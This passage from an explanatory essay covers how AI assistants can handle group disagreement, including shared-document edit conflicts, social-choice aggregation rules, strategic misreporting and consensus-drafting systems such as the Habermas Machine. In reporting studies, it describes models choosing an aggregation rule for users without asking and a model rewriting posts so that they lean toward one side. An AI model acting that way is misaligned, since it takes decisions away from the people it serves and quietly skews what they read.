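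In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026) found something similar with 18 pairs. When the AI was outside the pair's shared space, each person filtered what reached the other. If Owen asks his own assistant to summarize the blanket thread and pastes in only the part he likes, Hanna can't tell what he left out.

Sharing has disadvantages too. Sun, Islam and Wang compared ways of working in six small teams and found that using AI on a shared screen helped people coordinate but could limit what individuals contributed. Separate use brought in more varied ideas, which the team then had to combine. A larger experiment, *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), found a similar tradeoff. Its 414 participants chose among candidates in groups, with an AI facilitator for the whole group, one for each individual, or none. Groups with a shared facilitator felt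 more collaborative and were the best at bringing out facts about the strongest candidate. Groups with individual facilitators knew less but were better at using what they knew to make the right choice. When at least one member of these groups had enough information to prefer the best candidate, the group nearly always chose that candidate.

A team could combine the two by having members work out their views separately with an assistant, then having a shared assistant set out those views where everyone can read and correct them. None of these studies tested that sequence, but it would preserve some of the variety without letting each member decide what the others see.

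### When two editors want opposite changes

In a shared document, the people who disagree can change the text itself. Suppose the first page of the blanket's user guide includes the sentence "Never fold the blanket while it is switched on." Owen asks the assistant to delete it, saying it will frighten buyers. An hour later, Hanna asks the assistant to restore it in bold. The assistant has four main ways to handle such requests.

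| Method | What the other editor sees | Where it works well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent rewriting | The new text, if they happen to look | Typing errors and passages nobody disputes | The last person to ask wins |
| Suggestion | The old and new wording, with a button to accept or reject | Changes to a sentence someone else wrote | Whoever is allowed to press "accept" decides |
| Comment | The old wording, with a question or objection beside it | Disagreements about facts or about what the document is for | The existing text stays, however bad it is |
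| Parallel versions | Both wordings in full, with the reasons for each | Short passages that somebody must choose between soon | Readers have more to read, and the document isn't finished |

An assistant can edit a shared document without comment until a request would undo another person's deliberate change. To recognize such a request, it needs a record of who last changed each passage and why. Suppose Owen removes a warning and, an hour later, Hanna asks the assistant to restore it. The assistant can tell her that Owen removed it an hour ago and offer to post her change as a suggestion with her reason attached. Otherwise, she might not learn that they disagree until the warning disappears again.

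Suggestions work less well once both people have made up their minds. If either can accept or reject changes, Owen can reject Hanna's suggestion as easily as he deleted the sentence. After a second reversal, the assistant should stop editing the passage and show both versions to whoever decides what goes in the guide. It could also draft wording that both might accept, but it should offer that as a third version and not insert it into the text unannounced.

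While a disagreement over wording is unresolved, the document still has to show some version. Keeping the most recent one favors whoever edits fastest, and keeping the oldest favors whoever wrote the first draft. If one version could hurt somebody, the safer wording should stay until the person with authority over the document chooses, so a disputed warning on the first page would remain there. If little is at stake, the assistant can restore the last wording that neither editor objected to and mark the passage as disputed.

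This gets harder when each author has their own assistant, as in ChatGPT Space. Owen's assistant and Hanna's could keep deleting and restoring the sentence, each correctly following its user's instructions. The record of changes therefore has to be stored with the document, where both assistants can read it, and the rule against a third reversal has to apply to both.

Little direct evidence shows how well any of this works for people who disagree. *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (2025) studied 30 people in 14 groups who spent a week writing in a shared document with AI agents, but nearly all the groups had signed up together or already knew each other. Teams that chose to work together are unlikely to disagree about many sentences. A better test would give two editors opposite instructions for the same page, then check whether each noticed the other's changes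 and whether the final text depended on who asked last.

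## Combining preferences into one plan

An *aggregation rule* turns several people's preferences into one choice. An assistant that proposes one plan to a divided group is using such a rule, even if nobody chose it and the reply doesn't mention it.

Take a family of four adults, Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev, who will spend a week together at a beach, at a lake or in a city. None of them has the final say. Each has honestly scored the three places from 0 to 10.

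| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dev | Total | Product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 31 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Lake | 9 | 9 | 8 | 4 | 30 | 2,592 | 4 |
| City | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 | 1,296 | 6 |

### Five rules and three winners

Write *uᵢ*(*a*) for the score that person *i* gives to option *a*, and *n* for the number of people. Five common rules then work like this:

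| Rule | Which option wins | Winner here | Idea of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | The *a* for which more than *n*/2 people have *uᵢ*(*a*) > *uᵢ*(*b*), for every other option *b* | Beach | Everyone has one equal vote |
| Borda count | The largest Σ *bᵢ*(*a*), where *bᵢ*(*a*) is the number of options that *i* ranks below *a* | Beach (6 points, against 4 and 2) | Second choices should count too |
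| Highest total | The largest Σ *uᵢ*(*a*) | Beach | A point is worth the same whoever gets it |
| Highest product | The largest *u*₁(*a*) · *u*₂(*a*) · … · *uₙ*(*a*) | Lake | A point matters more to someone who has few |
| Least misery | The largest minimum of *uᵢ*(*a*) | City | The worst-off person comes first |

The product rule compares proportional changes in people's scores. Moving from the beach to the lake multiplies Dev's score by 4 and the others' scores by 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. The lake's product is 2.59 times the beach's, so the lake wins even though its scores add up to one point less.

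Each of these rules is defensible, but each has an obvious drawback. Majority and Borda don't account for how much Dev hates the beach. The highest total does, but three people's pleasure can outweigh his dislike. Under least misery, Dev gains 2 points compared with the lake, while the other three lose 8.

### Comparing one person's scores with another's

Dev never gives a rating above 6. He may not care much for holidays, or he may just be a strict marker. Masthoff (2004) points out in *Group modeling* that a 7 from someone who is always negative can be higher praise than a 9 from someone who likes everything.

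Suppose Dev is a strict marker and his scores should be three times as large: 3 for the beach, 12 for the lake and 18 for the city. The totals become 33, 38 and 36, so the lake now has the highest total. Least misery also switches to the lake, from the city. The product rule still picks the lake, because tripling Dev's scores triples every product.

One remedy is to divide each person's scores by their own highest score. The lake then has the highest total, with 3.27 against 3.17 for the beach and 2.80 for the city. But this treats Dev's mild liking for the city as equal to Ana's delight in the beach, which may be wrong. Arithmetic can't settle this, because the scores don't show how much each person will enjoy the week. Someone has to judge that, or the family has to agree to count a point the same whoever gives it.

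The product rule avoids this problem, but its result depends on where each person's zero is set. If we add 5 to each of Dev's scores, every total rises by 5 and the beach still has the highest. But the products become 6,000 for the beach, 5,832 for the lake and 2,376 for the city, so the beach replaces the lake as the winner. Zero therefore needs a clear meaning. John Nash's 1950 bargaining theory sets it at what each person would get if the group failed to agree. For this family, 0 could mean "no better than staying at home", and the assistant would drop any place that someone scores below 0.

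John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 is the best-known argument for adding up members' utilities. If each member chooses consistently among gambles, the group does too, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group must be maximizing a weighted sum of the members' utilities. A family that accepts these conditions has a reason to reject the product rule and least misery. But a family that thinks tossing a coin between the beach and the city is fairer than just picking one breaks the condition that the group choose consistently. The theorem's utilities also come from choices among gambles, and a quick score out of 10 may not measure the same thing.

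The theorem also doesn't determine the weights, so maximizing the weighted sum can lead to any of the three holidays. If everyone else's weight is 1, the beach wins when Dev's weight is below 1⅓, the lake wins between 1⅓ and 4, and the city wins above 4.

### What rankings can and can't do

An assistant could avoid comparing scores by asking only for rankings. Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951 limits what that can achieve. It concerns rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking. With three or more options, no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

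- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how members order those two.
- No one person's ranking always decides the group's.

The Borda count violates the condition about pairs. Suppose the family's list also has three places that nobody wants and everyone ranks last. The beach gets 18 points, the lake 16 and the city 14. If Dev then moves the three unwanted places above the beach, the beach drops to 15 and the lake wins with 16, even though nobody has changed how they rank the beach against the lake.

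Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out fair group decisions or mean that every group will have trouble combining its rankings. Majority voting can produce a cycle for some sets of rankings, but in this family the beach beats each of the other places by three to one. With only two options, majority voting meets all the theorem's conditions. The theorem also doesn't cover rules that use scores people can compare, so a family that agrees on what a point means can add up its scores without contradicting it.

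### When someone exaggerates

Dev may have had a motive for moving those unwanted places, and he also has a motive to misstate his scores under the highest-total rule. If he scores the lake at 6, its total rises from 30 to 32 and it beats the beach, so he gets a holiday he really scores at 4 instead of 1. He can't get the city this way, because even if he gives it 10 and the beach 0, the city loses by 28 to 30.

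Changing the rule changes who gains from lying. Under the product rule, Dev can score the lake at 1, which cuts its product to 648, so the city wins. Under least misery, Ana can score both the lake and the city at 0. The beach then wins with the highest minimum score, 1, and Dev has to go to the place he hates, even though the rule is meant to protect the worst-off person.

Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) showed that this problem is general. If at least three options can win and the rule involves no chance, then either one person always gets their way or somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting. Dev won't necessarily lie, and he can reliably gain from lying only if he knows the other scores. An assistant can make this harder by collecting all the scores before it shows any.

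If everyone exaggerates, the scores lose most of their value. Ana, Ben and Cleo give the beach 10 and everything else 0, Dev does the opposite, and the beach wins by 30 to 10. This works like a majority vote, and the scores no longer show that three of the family like the lake almost as much as the beach.

Some questions don't have this problem because people's preferences follow a simple pattern. Suppose the four want to spend $800, $1,000, $1,400 and $2,000, and each likes a budget less the further it is from their own figure. If the assistant takes the second-lowest figure, $1,000, nobody can gain by lying. The person who wants $2,000 could say $5,000 and change nothing. If the assistant took the average instead, that lie would raise the budget by $750.

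### Learning preferences from what people do

An assistant might watch how people behave instead of asking for scores. In an *assistance game*, a machine acts for a person whose goals it has to learn. With one person, both do better when the machine learns those goals correctly. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study what happens when the machine serves several people with different goals.

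In their model, each person *h* has a private reward function, which gives the value of each outcome to that person. The people act first and a robot watches them. It estimates their rewards, then does whatever maximizes a combination of them, such as the sum. Each person's payoff is

*U*ₕ = α · (value to *h* of their own actions) + (1 − α) · (value to *h* of the robot's actions).

If α is small, people care mostly about what the robot will do later, so their behavior works like a vote and Gibbard's theorem applies. The incentive to mislead appeared in a small simulated grid with two people and a standard learning method. The second person did best by acting naturally when the two wanted similar things, but did better by taking a misleading route when they wanted different things.

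The proposed remedy is to make α larger, so that people lose something by pretending. In the shared-control version, people take turns operating the robot and live with the results before it acts alone. Suppose Dev could win the lake for August by spending weekends there as if he loved it, when he would rather be in the city. The lake is worth 3 points more to him than the beach. If he loses 0.2 points each weekend he pretends, 15 weekends cancel the gain. Fickinger and colleagues prove that in voting by demonstration, honesty is everyone's best strategy if there are enough rounds and each person's favorite is better than their next choice by some minimum amount.

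Even a few real consequences can reduce the incentive to vote dishonestly. In a follow-up, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) consider three people who vote among three options, with ties broken at random. If voting has no direct consequences, a third of possible preferences give someone a reason to vote dishonestly. If a person's own choice matters to them as much as the robot's, the share falls to a ninth.

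Even when people act honestly, their behavior reveals too little about their preferences beyond their first choice. The robot would see three family members go to the beach and one to the city, but it would never learn that the lake was a good second choice. Fickinger and colleagues add a procedure in which the robot won't repeat an action that a person has already chosen, so people have to reveal their next choice. With *M* options, the best possible total can still exceed the robot's total by a factor that grows roughly as √(*M* log *M*).

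The model also assumes that each person's rewards add up to the same amount. In the holiday example, that assumption alone gives the lake the highest total instead of the beach, so it determines the choice the family disagrees about. A family also can't take fifteen trial holidays, so the remedy is better suited to small, repeated choices, such as the temperature of a shared room.

### How people choose for a group

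Theory doesn't single out one rule, so researchers have studied which rules people use. Masthoff gave 39 computing students the ratings that three imaginary viewers had given to ten video clips, and asked which clips the group should watch if it had time for one, two and so on up to seven. Seven students exactly followed the highest average, which ranks options the same way as the highest total. Five exactly followed least misery, and six more nearly did. Another five used "average without misery", which drops any item that someone scores below a threshold and then takes the highest average. Nobody followed plurality voting, in which the option with the most first choices wins.

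Under average without misery, the family goes to the lake if the threshold is 3 and to the city if it is 5, so the threshold matters as much as the rule.

Eight students chose a clip that three viewers rated 6, 6 and 5 before one that the same viewers rated 6, 9 and 7, so two viewers lost out and nobody gained. The only plausible explanation Masthoff could find was that the students put fairness above pleasure. An assistant shouldn't pursue equality by choosing an option that is worse for some members of the group and better for none.

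In a second experiment, people judged finished sequences of clips. They cared more than Masthoff had expected about each viewer getting their favorite clip, even when someone else hated it. People may accept some misery in a series that they wouldn't accept in a single choice.

Barile, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating explainable social choice-based aggregation strategies for group recommendation*, asked 399 people to judge a restaurant recommended to four imaginary friends. A restaurant that one friend rated 5 out of 5 and the other three rated 1 scored worst on every measure. Participants thought least misery was fairer than majority voting or approval voting (which counts how many people rate an option above some level), but not significantly fairer than the highest total. That difference is probably noise, since majority voting, approval voting and the highest total all recommend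 the same restaurant based on the friends' ratings.

A second study, with 288 people, used groups of five choosing among ten restaurants after three earlier visits. No rule was best for every group. Taking turns did well when the group had two camps or mostly agreed, and choosing the restaurant with the highest total score did best when everybody wanted something different. For groups with one dissenter, like Dev's family, the main lesson was to avoid choosing whichever restaurant got the single highest score. In both studies the judges were outsiders, so the choice didn't affect them.

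### What language models do with the choice

Group recommenders, which suggest films or restaurants to several people at once, traditionally combine the members' preferences with one fixed rule. Language models can propose a place from a family's scores without being given a rule. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, found that the proposed place often had the highest total score, while the models' explanations typically referred to averaging.

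*Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) tested three more recent models on 1,200 cases in which the highest total and least misery favored different options. Each case had two users and five options. Half the cases used invented scores and half used real film ratings. Some prompts left open who should decide how to combine the preferences. In others, the users kept that decision or handed it to the model.

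| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose an option when the prompt left it open | 93% | 98% | 96% |
| Chose an option when users kept the decision | 1 case | 0 cases | 0 cases |
| Chose an option when users handed over the decision | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Picked the highest total after users handed over the decision (invented scores) | 79% | 53% | 81% |
| Picked the highest total after users handed over the decision (film ratings) | 58% | 41% | 86% |
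| Picked differently when given an identical prompt again | 8% | 20% | 10% |

All three models applied both rules perfectly when told which to use. When they weren't told, they nearly always picked an option without asking which rule to apply. Their pick depended on the model, the kind of scores and, to some extent, chance. Two families with identical wishes could get different holidays because they use different companies' products, and neither would know that the result depended on a choice of rule.

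A short instruction can be enough to fix this. When users kept the decision, the models almost always set out which option each approach would favor and asked which approach to use. When both users had the same favorite, the models still mostly answered, though Qwen did so in only 83% of those cases. Group chats will be harder, because real conversations rarely come with tidy scores for two people. *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity* (2025) tested models that had been told which rule to apply. According to Du's summary, their performance depended on the group's complexity and on how the prompt presented its preferences.

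Alternatively, a model can choose the rule for each group. In *Consensus vs. Dissent*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026) trained a small model on human ratings to predict how fair, satisfying and agreeable people would find a recommendation. Their system applied six rules and chose the recommendation with the best predicted ratings. Then 284 people judged the results on a scale from −3 to 3.

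| | Model chooses the rule | Taking turns | Highest total | Least misery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair to everyone | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Members will be satisfied | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Members will agree | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

The advantage over taking turns is small, and the difference in fairness across all the rules wasn't statistically significant. The method did best in groups with two camps, where people found its choices significantly fairer than those made by picking the highest total.

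In the holiday example, however, whoever chooses between total, product and least misery after seeing the scores also chooses between the beach, the lake and the city. An assistant may do this in good faith, but the family can't tell that from favoritism. It's better to agree on the rule before anyone gives a score. If that is too formal, the assistant can show the family which destination each rule leads to whenever the rules disagree.

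### Explaining the plan

Barile and colleagues found that explaining a recommendation did not make it seem fairer, more satisfying or more likely to win agreement in either of their two scenarios. Some participants got a sentence about the rule, such as that a restaurant "achieves the highest total rating". In the smaller scenario, some also got the details behind it.

The sentences may have given too little information to help, and one could mislead. The explanation for least misery was that no member "has a real problem with" the restaurant, but in the four friends' case, two had rated it 2 out of 5. Picking the least bad option doesn't guarantee a good one, and the explanation shouldn't imply that it does.

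People seem to want an explanation that they can check. Lee, Choi and Mutlu (2025), in *MAP*, built a system that plans for several people in three stages, based on research on conflict resolution:

1. **Reflection:** it collects everyone's preferences, schedules and rules.
2. **Analysis:** it drafts a plan, resolves conflicts and explains which rules it used.
3. **Feedback:** users correct the plan or the preferences behind it, and the system revises it.

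One agent, the planner, deals with the user, while two others find the relevant information. In tests with 60 rules and 12 conflicts per scenario, this arrangement clearly beat a single GPT-4 chat agent, which found only about half of the preferences. An assistant can't resolve a conflict fairly if it has overlooked one side. Newer models would probably miss fewer preferences, but it still makes sense to find them before resolving conflicts.

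Twelve people then used MAP to make weekly plans for imaginary groups, such as housemates who share a thermostat. Ten thought that spotting and resolving conflicts was a good job for AI, because people find it tiring. But they wanted to see which rules the system had considered, which it had missed and how it had resolved each conflict. One suggested that the system flag preferences it was unsure about. Another complained that "sometimes it followed my preferences at the expense of my roommate's" and at other times it did the reverse.

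For the holiday, such an explanation might read: "I suggest the lake. The beach has a slightly higher total, 31 to 30, but its lowest score is 1 and the lake's is 4. If you'd rather no score were below 6, the city is the better choice. I've assumed you all want to travel together." Each member can check this against their own scores and dispute the assumption. The other three could also guess who gave the beach a 1, so the assistant should give the same warning beforehand as for any private answer in a small group.

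### Alternatives to a single compromise

Sometimes the family shouldn't choose among these three options. *Towards LLM-Enhanced Group Recommender Systems* (2025) argues that simple aggregation may satisfy close friends with similar tastes, but that groups with conflicting preferences need help negotiating.

**Taking turns** spreads the disappointment over time, but it isn't automatically fair to a minority. Compare four years of holidays:

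| Points over four years | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person picks once | 36 | 36 | 36 | 9 |
| Beach and city alternate | 32 | 32 | 32 | 14 |
| Lake every year | 36 | 36 | 32 | 16 |

If each person picks once, Dev goes to the beach three years out of four. Alternating between the two camps is better for him. Going to the lake every year is better still for him and leaves nobody worse off than alternating would, so a good compromise can beat taking turns. But if everyone scored the lake two points lower, either way of taking turns would be better for all four people. Taking turns also requires the assistant to remember whose turn it is, which may not be possible in a single chat.

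**Splitting into subgroups** gives three people the beach and Dev the city. Ana and Ben then score 1 point higher than at the lake, and Cleo and Dev score 2 points higher. Splitting up is worth doing if each of them would lose less than that by being apart. If the point of the week is to be together, they would probably lose more, but they could still split up for a day or two.

**Vetoes** protect people from the worst outcomes. Unlimited vetoes don't work because people with different favorites could strike out every option. With one veto each, Dev would strike out the beach, the others would strike out the city, and the lake would remain. Vetoes are for strong dislikes, so if someone can't fly or can't afford a place, the assistant should treat that as a fixed limit and remove the option before anyone scores it.

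**Trades across issues** can do better than any of these, but the assistant has to find out why people object. Suppose Dev dislikes the beach mainly because of the crowds in August. He would score the beach in June 7, and the other three would score it 9. Dev accepts the beach, and the others accept June. This plan has a total of 34, a product of 5,103 and a lowest score of 7, so it beats all three original options on each measure. A majority vote would still choose August, because three people prefer it by one point.

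Meeting in the middle can be worse than letting either side win. If half the family wants dinner at 5:30, before a film at 7, and the other half wants it at 9:30, after the film, dinner at 7:30 makes everyone miss the film. Similarly, a group split between the beach and the city might all score a motel halfway between them at 0, because it has neither sea nor museums. Splitting the difference works for a budget or a thermostat, where a value between two people's favorites is usually tolerable to both. For other choices, the assistant should treat the midpoint as a new option and ask people to score it, because it can't infer their opinion of the middle from their scores for the two ends.

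## Drafting a text that opposing members can accept

A group that needs a shared statement, policy or message can choose among any number of texts, whereas a family planning a holiday can choose only among places that exist. An assistant can write dozens of drafts in a minute, including some that no member would have proposed.

Suppose the argument about March 3 leads Ruth to ask her five colleagues for a rule on when test results can delay a launch. She will adopt any rule that all five can accept. Each privately tells the assistant what they want, and it writes four drafts. The table shows how strongly the assistant expects each person to agree with each draft, from 1 to 7.

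| Draft | Marta | Owen | Luis | Devi | Hanna | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Once shops have reserved space, the date stands." | 6 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 4.8 | 1 |
| B: "No launch while any test failure is unexplained." | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 4.2 | 2 |
| C: "We launch on time and never compromise on safety." | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.2 | 4 |
| D: "We promise shops a month, and name the day once the overnight tests have passed." | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5.6 | 5 |

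Owen asked for A, and Hanna asked for B. C sounds agreeable but settles nothing. Nobody proposed D, but it lets the shops plan and gives Hanna time to finish her tests.

### Predicting what each member will accept

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, built the system that later work in this area starts from. They put 3,211 people in the UK into small groups and asked them political questions, such as whether to lower speed limits. Each person typed a short opinion, and the system then took three steps:

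1. **Write 16 candidate statements.** Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind, read the question and the group's opinions. The researchers had trained it further on statements that earlier participants rated highly for quality.
2. **Predict each person's agreement.** A reward model read one person's opinion and one candidate, and scored how much that person would agree. It had learned this from people's ratings of earlier candidates.
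3. **Rank the candidates.** A welfare function combined the predicted scores *u*₁ to *uₙ* into one number, and the system returned the candidate with the highest.

The welfare function was

*W* = [ (*u*₁¹⁻ᵅ + *u*₂¹⁻ᵅ + … + *uₙ*¹⁻ᵅ) / *n* ]^(1/(1 − α)),

where α sets how much the lowest scores matter. If α is 0, this is the average. At 1 it becomes the product rule, and as α grows it approaches least misery.

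The main version of the system used the average. More than 70% of the time, groups preferred its statements to those of models that were only prompted. Members also preferred its best statement to the best opinion from the rest of their group 65% of the time, though nobody had written those opinions as compromises. About half the questions divided the group at the start. On 41% of those, one of the system's statements got at least mild agreement from everyone.

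Changing the welfare function made no reliable difference to the ratings, which is surprising because the three functions picked three different places for Ana's family. One possible reason is that a single draft can be best under every function. Of the four drafts, D has the highest average, product and minimum, so all three functions pick it. When a model can write an option like that, the group may not need to decide whose loss matters most. The 16 candidates may also have been too alike for the choice of function to matter.

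Bakker and colleagues also secretly left out one or two members' opinions when generating some statements. The people left out agreed with these statements 0.47 points less on a seven-point scale, so the system wasn't just writing things that anyone would like. But they rated the statements' quality about as highly as the others did. A statement can therefore read well even if it ignores somebody, and Ruth couldn't tell from a rule's wording that the assistant had never heard from Devi. For this reason, the assistant should list whose views it used and who has accepted the text.

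### The Habermas Machine

DeepMind's next system added real votes and a chance to object. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. It works like this:

1. **Private opinions.** Each member of a group of about five spends five minutes writing a paragraph that the others don't see.
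2. **Candidate statements.** A language model writes many possible group statements.
3. **Predicted rankings.** A second model predicts how each member would rank them.
4. **A simulated election.** Software combines the predicted rankings by the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time and stops near-identical ones from splitting the vote. The winner goes to the group, along with the winners of other simulated elections.
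5. **A real election.** The members rank these statements, and the same method picks one.
6. **Critiques and revision.** Each member privately writes what is wrong with the winner. The model drafts new statements using the critiques, the members vote again, and then they choose between the original winner and the revised one.

One question takes about 15 minutes. Across all the experiments, 5,734 people in the UK took part.

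To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator, who earned a bonus for every statement the group liked best. Members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators had some training but weren't professionals, and they had no round of critiques to work from. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

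The critiques helped. Participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work in, so another 245 people wrote critiques and then ranked machine-written revisions made with and without those critiques. They ranked the revisions made with the critiques higher.

Groups were also less divided afterwards. Tessler and colleagues measured the gap between the shares of members on each side of an issue, so a group split four to one scores 60 percentage points, and a wider gap means more agreement. The gap grew by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a group statement, and their groups didn't converge.

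When a question split a group, the minority made up 29% of the members on average. The researchers estimated how much each side's opinions counted in the statement, using software that represents the meaning of a text as numbers. The minority's weight was 0.29 in the first statement, which matched its share of the group, and 0.36 after the critiques. But the members' own views moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority, so Hanna's view might get extra space in the text even as someone who shared it changes sides.

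Those weights are averages, so they don't protect any particular minority. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, point out that the Schulze method follows the majority. It would choose A from the four drafts, because Marta, Owen and Luis rank A first and so A beats every other draft by three to two. Hanna's 1 doesn't change that result. The model that writes the candidate drafts might not produce one as one-sided as A, but if it did, the election wouldn't remove it.

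Chooi and colleagues propose the *proportional veto core* instead. Members can jointly block a statement if the share of alternatives they all prefer to it is larger than the rest of the group's share of the membership. Devi and Hanna both prefer three of the four drafts (75%) to A, and the other three people make up 60% of the team, so the two can block A. No members can block D, so it is in the core. In practice, members can take turns striking out their least favorite statements. With 16 candidates, the number in each of the Habermas Machine's simulated elections, five people would strike out three each and one would remain.

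This protection depends on the mix of drafts. If 12 of the 16 were versions of A, Devi and Hanna could remove only six. So an assistant should write the same number of drafts from each member's point of view before anyone starts striking them out. Chooi and colleagues have tested their method only on simulated voters.

An ordinary assistant can copy the Habermas Machine's steps, but it may not predict people's reactions to drafts as well. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), DeepMind's researchers attribute most of the statements' popularity to these predictions and the simulated election. Their prediction model, trained on people's ratings, also outperformed a larger and newer general-purpose model. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) rebuilt the procedure with a small open model, Gemma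 2 9B, and found no clear gain from more candidate statements. The score on an automatic measure that focuses on the worst-served person was 15.5 with either one candidate or 50. Current models probably predict people's reactions better than Gemma 2 9B, but a team of five can vote on the drafts instead of relying on predictions.

### Several statements instead of one

Some groups don't need a single text. If a company asks 100 employees about working from home, five statements that cover the range of opinion may be more useful than one that everybody can tolerate. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, developed a method for writing such a set so that each statement represents an equal share of the people. It relies on two kinds of question, or *queries*, to a language model:

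- **Discriminative:** how highly would person *i* rate statement *s*?
- **Generative:** for a set of people *S* and a number *r*, which possible statement has the highest *r*th-best rating among the people in *S*?

With 100 people and *r* = 20, the generative query searches for a statement that some group of 20 would all rate as highly as possible, regardless of how the other 80 would rate it.

To write *k* statements for *n* people, the procedure first gets the statement that best suits a group of *n*/*k* people. It adds that statement to the set, matches it to the *n*/*k* people who like it most, and removes those people. Then it repeats with whoever is left.

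Fish and colleagues proved that the result satisfies a condition they call *balanced justified representation*. If at least *n*/*k* people would all rate some statement θ or higher, whether or not anyone has written it, then the procedure matches at least one of them to a statement they rate θ or higher. This guarantee is modest, since the others may be matched to statements they rate below θ. It also assumes that the model answers both queries perfectly. When GPT-4o predicted people's ratings on a seven-level scale, it was off by 0.93 levels on average.

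In a trial, 100 Americans described their views on abortion, and the procedure turned their answers into five statements. Three supported abortion rights and one opposed them. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but wanted it legal in cases of special hardship. The researchers then asked 100 new people to rate the statements and matched 20 people to each, choosing the matches that gave the highest ratings. Of the 100, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When GPT-4o simply read all the answers and wrote five statements, the figure was 78, so the model rather than the procedure accounted for much of the success.

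*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) describes a more recent version, PROSE, which needs only some text from each person and a target length for the set of statements. PROSE still has trouble with the generative query, which is much harder than the other of the two queries, and compensates by considering many statements.

If the number of statements, *k*, is 1, the procedure is the same as least misery. If *k* equals *n*, the group gets only a list of each person's opinion. A set of statements can show Ruth where a large department stands, but she can't adopt five launch rules at once. For five people, the summary she already has shows their positions just as well. A set is most useful in a large group before drafting begins, because it shows whether a single text has any chance of being accepted.

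### Agreement through vagueness

The most obvious way to get everyone to accept a text is to leave out whatever they disagree about, as C does. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, warns that people agree more easily on bland or abstract statements, so a method that selects only for agreement may favor such statements. Tessler, Evans and colleagues expect the Habermas Machine to have the same problem if it serves much larger groups.

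Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested whether vagueness really wins people over. Their measure takes a rule and a specific case, and asks people whether the rule permits the case and whether it prohibits it. If *x* is the average judgment that the rule permits it, from 0 to 1, the disagreement is

*d* = 4*x*(1 − *x*).

Suppose two of 40 controllers overheat ten days before a launch and nobody knows why. Under C, three of the five team members might say the launch can go ahead and two might say it can't. Then *x* is 0.6 and *d* is 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. Under D, all five would say it can't, so *d* is 0. The rule's ambiguity is the average of *d* over many cases.

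The researchers used language models to write the cases and play the people, and then scored the Habermas Machine's statements. As the statements got vaguer, fewer participants strongly agreed and more were neutral or agreed slightly, but the number who disagreed hardly changed. On Pol.is, a platform where people vote on one another's proposals, vaguer proposals didn't reliably win more support across opposing camps either.

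This result favors clear rules, but the evidence is indirect. The models' scores correlated only moderately (0.48) with scores from real people, on one set of 20 university speech policies. The analysis also can't show that vagueness caused the difference. Finally, the participants had no deadline, and a tired team facing one has more reason to accept C than strangers in an online study do.

As a safeguard, the assistant can give each member two or three of the cases before a vote and ask what the draft would require in each. This can also improve a clear draft. For example, the assistant could ask whether the tests in D have passed if one controller in 400 softens. If the five members give different answers, the rule needs another sentence. The assistant shouldn't rely on its own impression of how clear a text is. When the researchers asked models directly to judge how ambiguous policies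 were in a set designed to mislead, the models ranked them in nearly the reverse of the right order.

### Persuasion by good writing

On two-thirds of the questions, participants told Tessler and colleagues that the final group statement expressed their current view better than the paragraph they had written. The machine-written statement may have captured what they had in common. It was also more polished than their own paragraphs, which averaged 65 words and took five minutes to write, so people may have adopted a view because it was well put.

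A model can also change the opinion a text expresses while improving its wording. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), models rewrote people's posts on disputed topics, and Gemma 3 12B consistently made posts about feminism more supportive of it. If a model did the same to a group's statement, every member would be voting on a text that the model had shifted toward one side.

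Tessler and colleagues found that groups shown more statements leaning to one side were no more likely to move to that side, which counts against a simple bias in the model. Groups seemed to converge in much the same way when a human mediator's statement won, so the convergence may come from mediation in general. In the experiment with missing opinions, people whose opinions had been left out agreed less with the statements but rated their quality about the same, so good writing can't explain the difference in agreement.

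A balanced text may still persuade people by being fluent. Bakker and colleagues raise a related worry, that people may treat quality as a sign of agreement, which would give confident writers more influence. As a precaution, the assistant can show each member their own original words beside the draft and ask what is missing. It can also keep the drafts short and plain, since a launch rule doesn't need to be eloquent.

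### Losing the discussion

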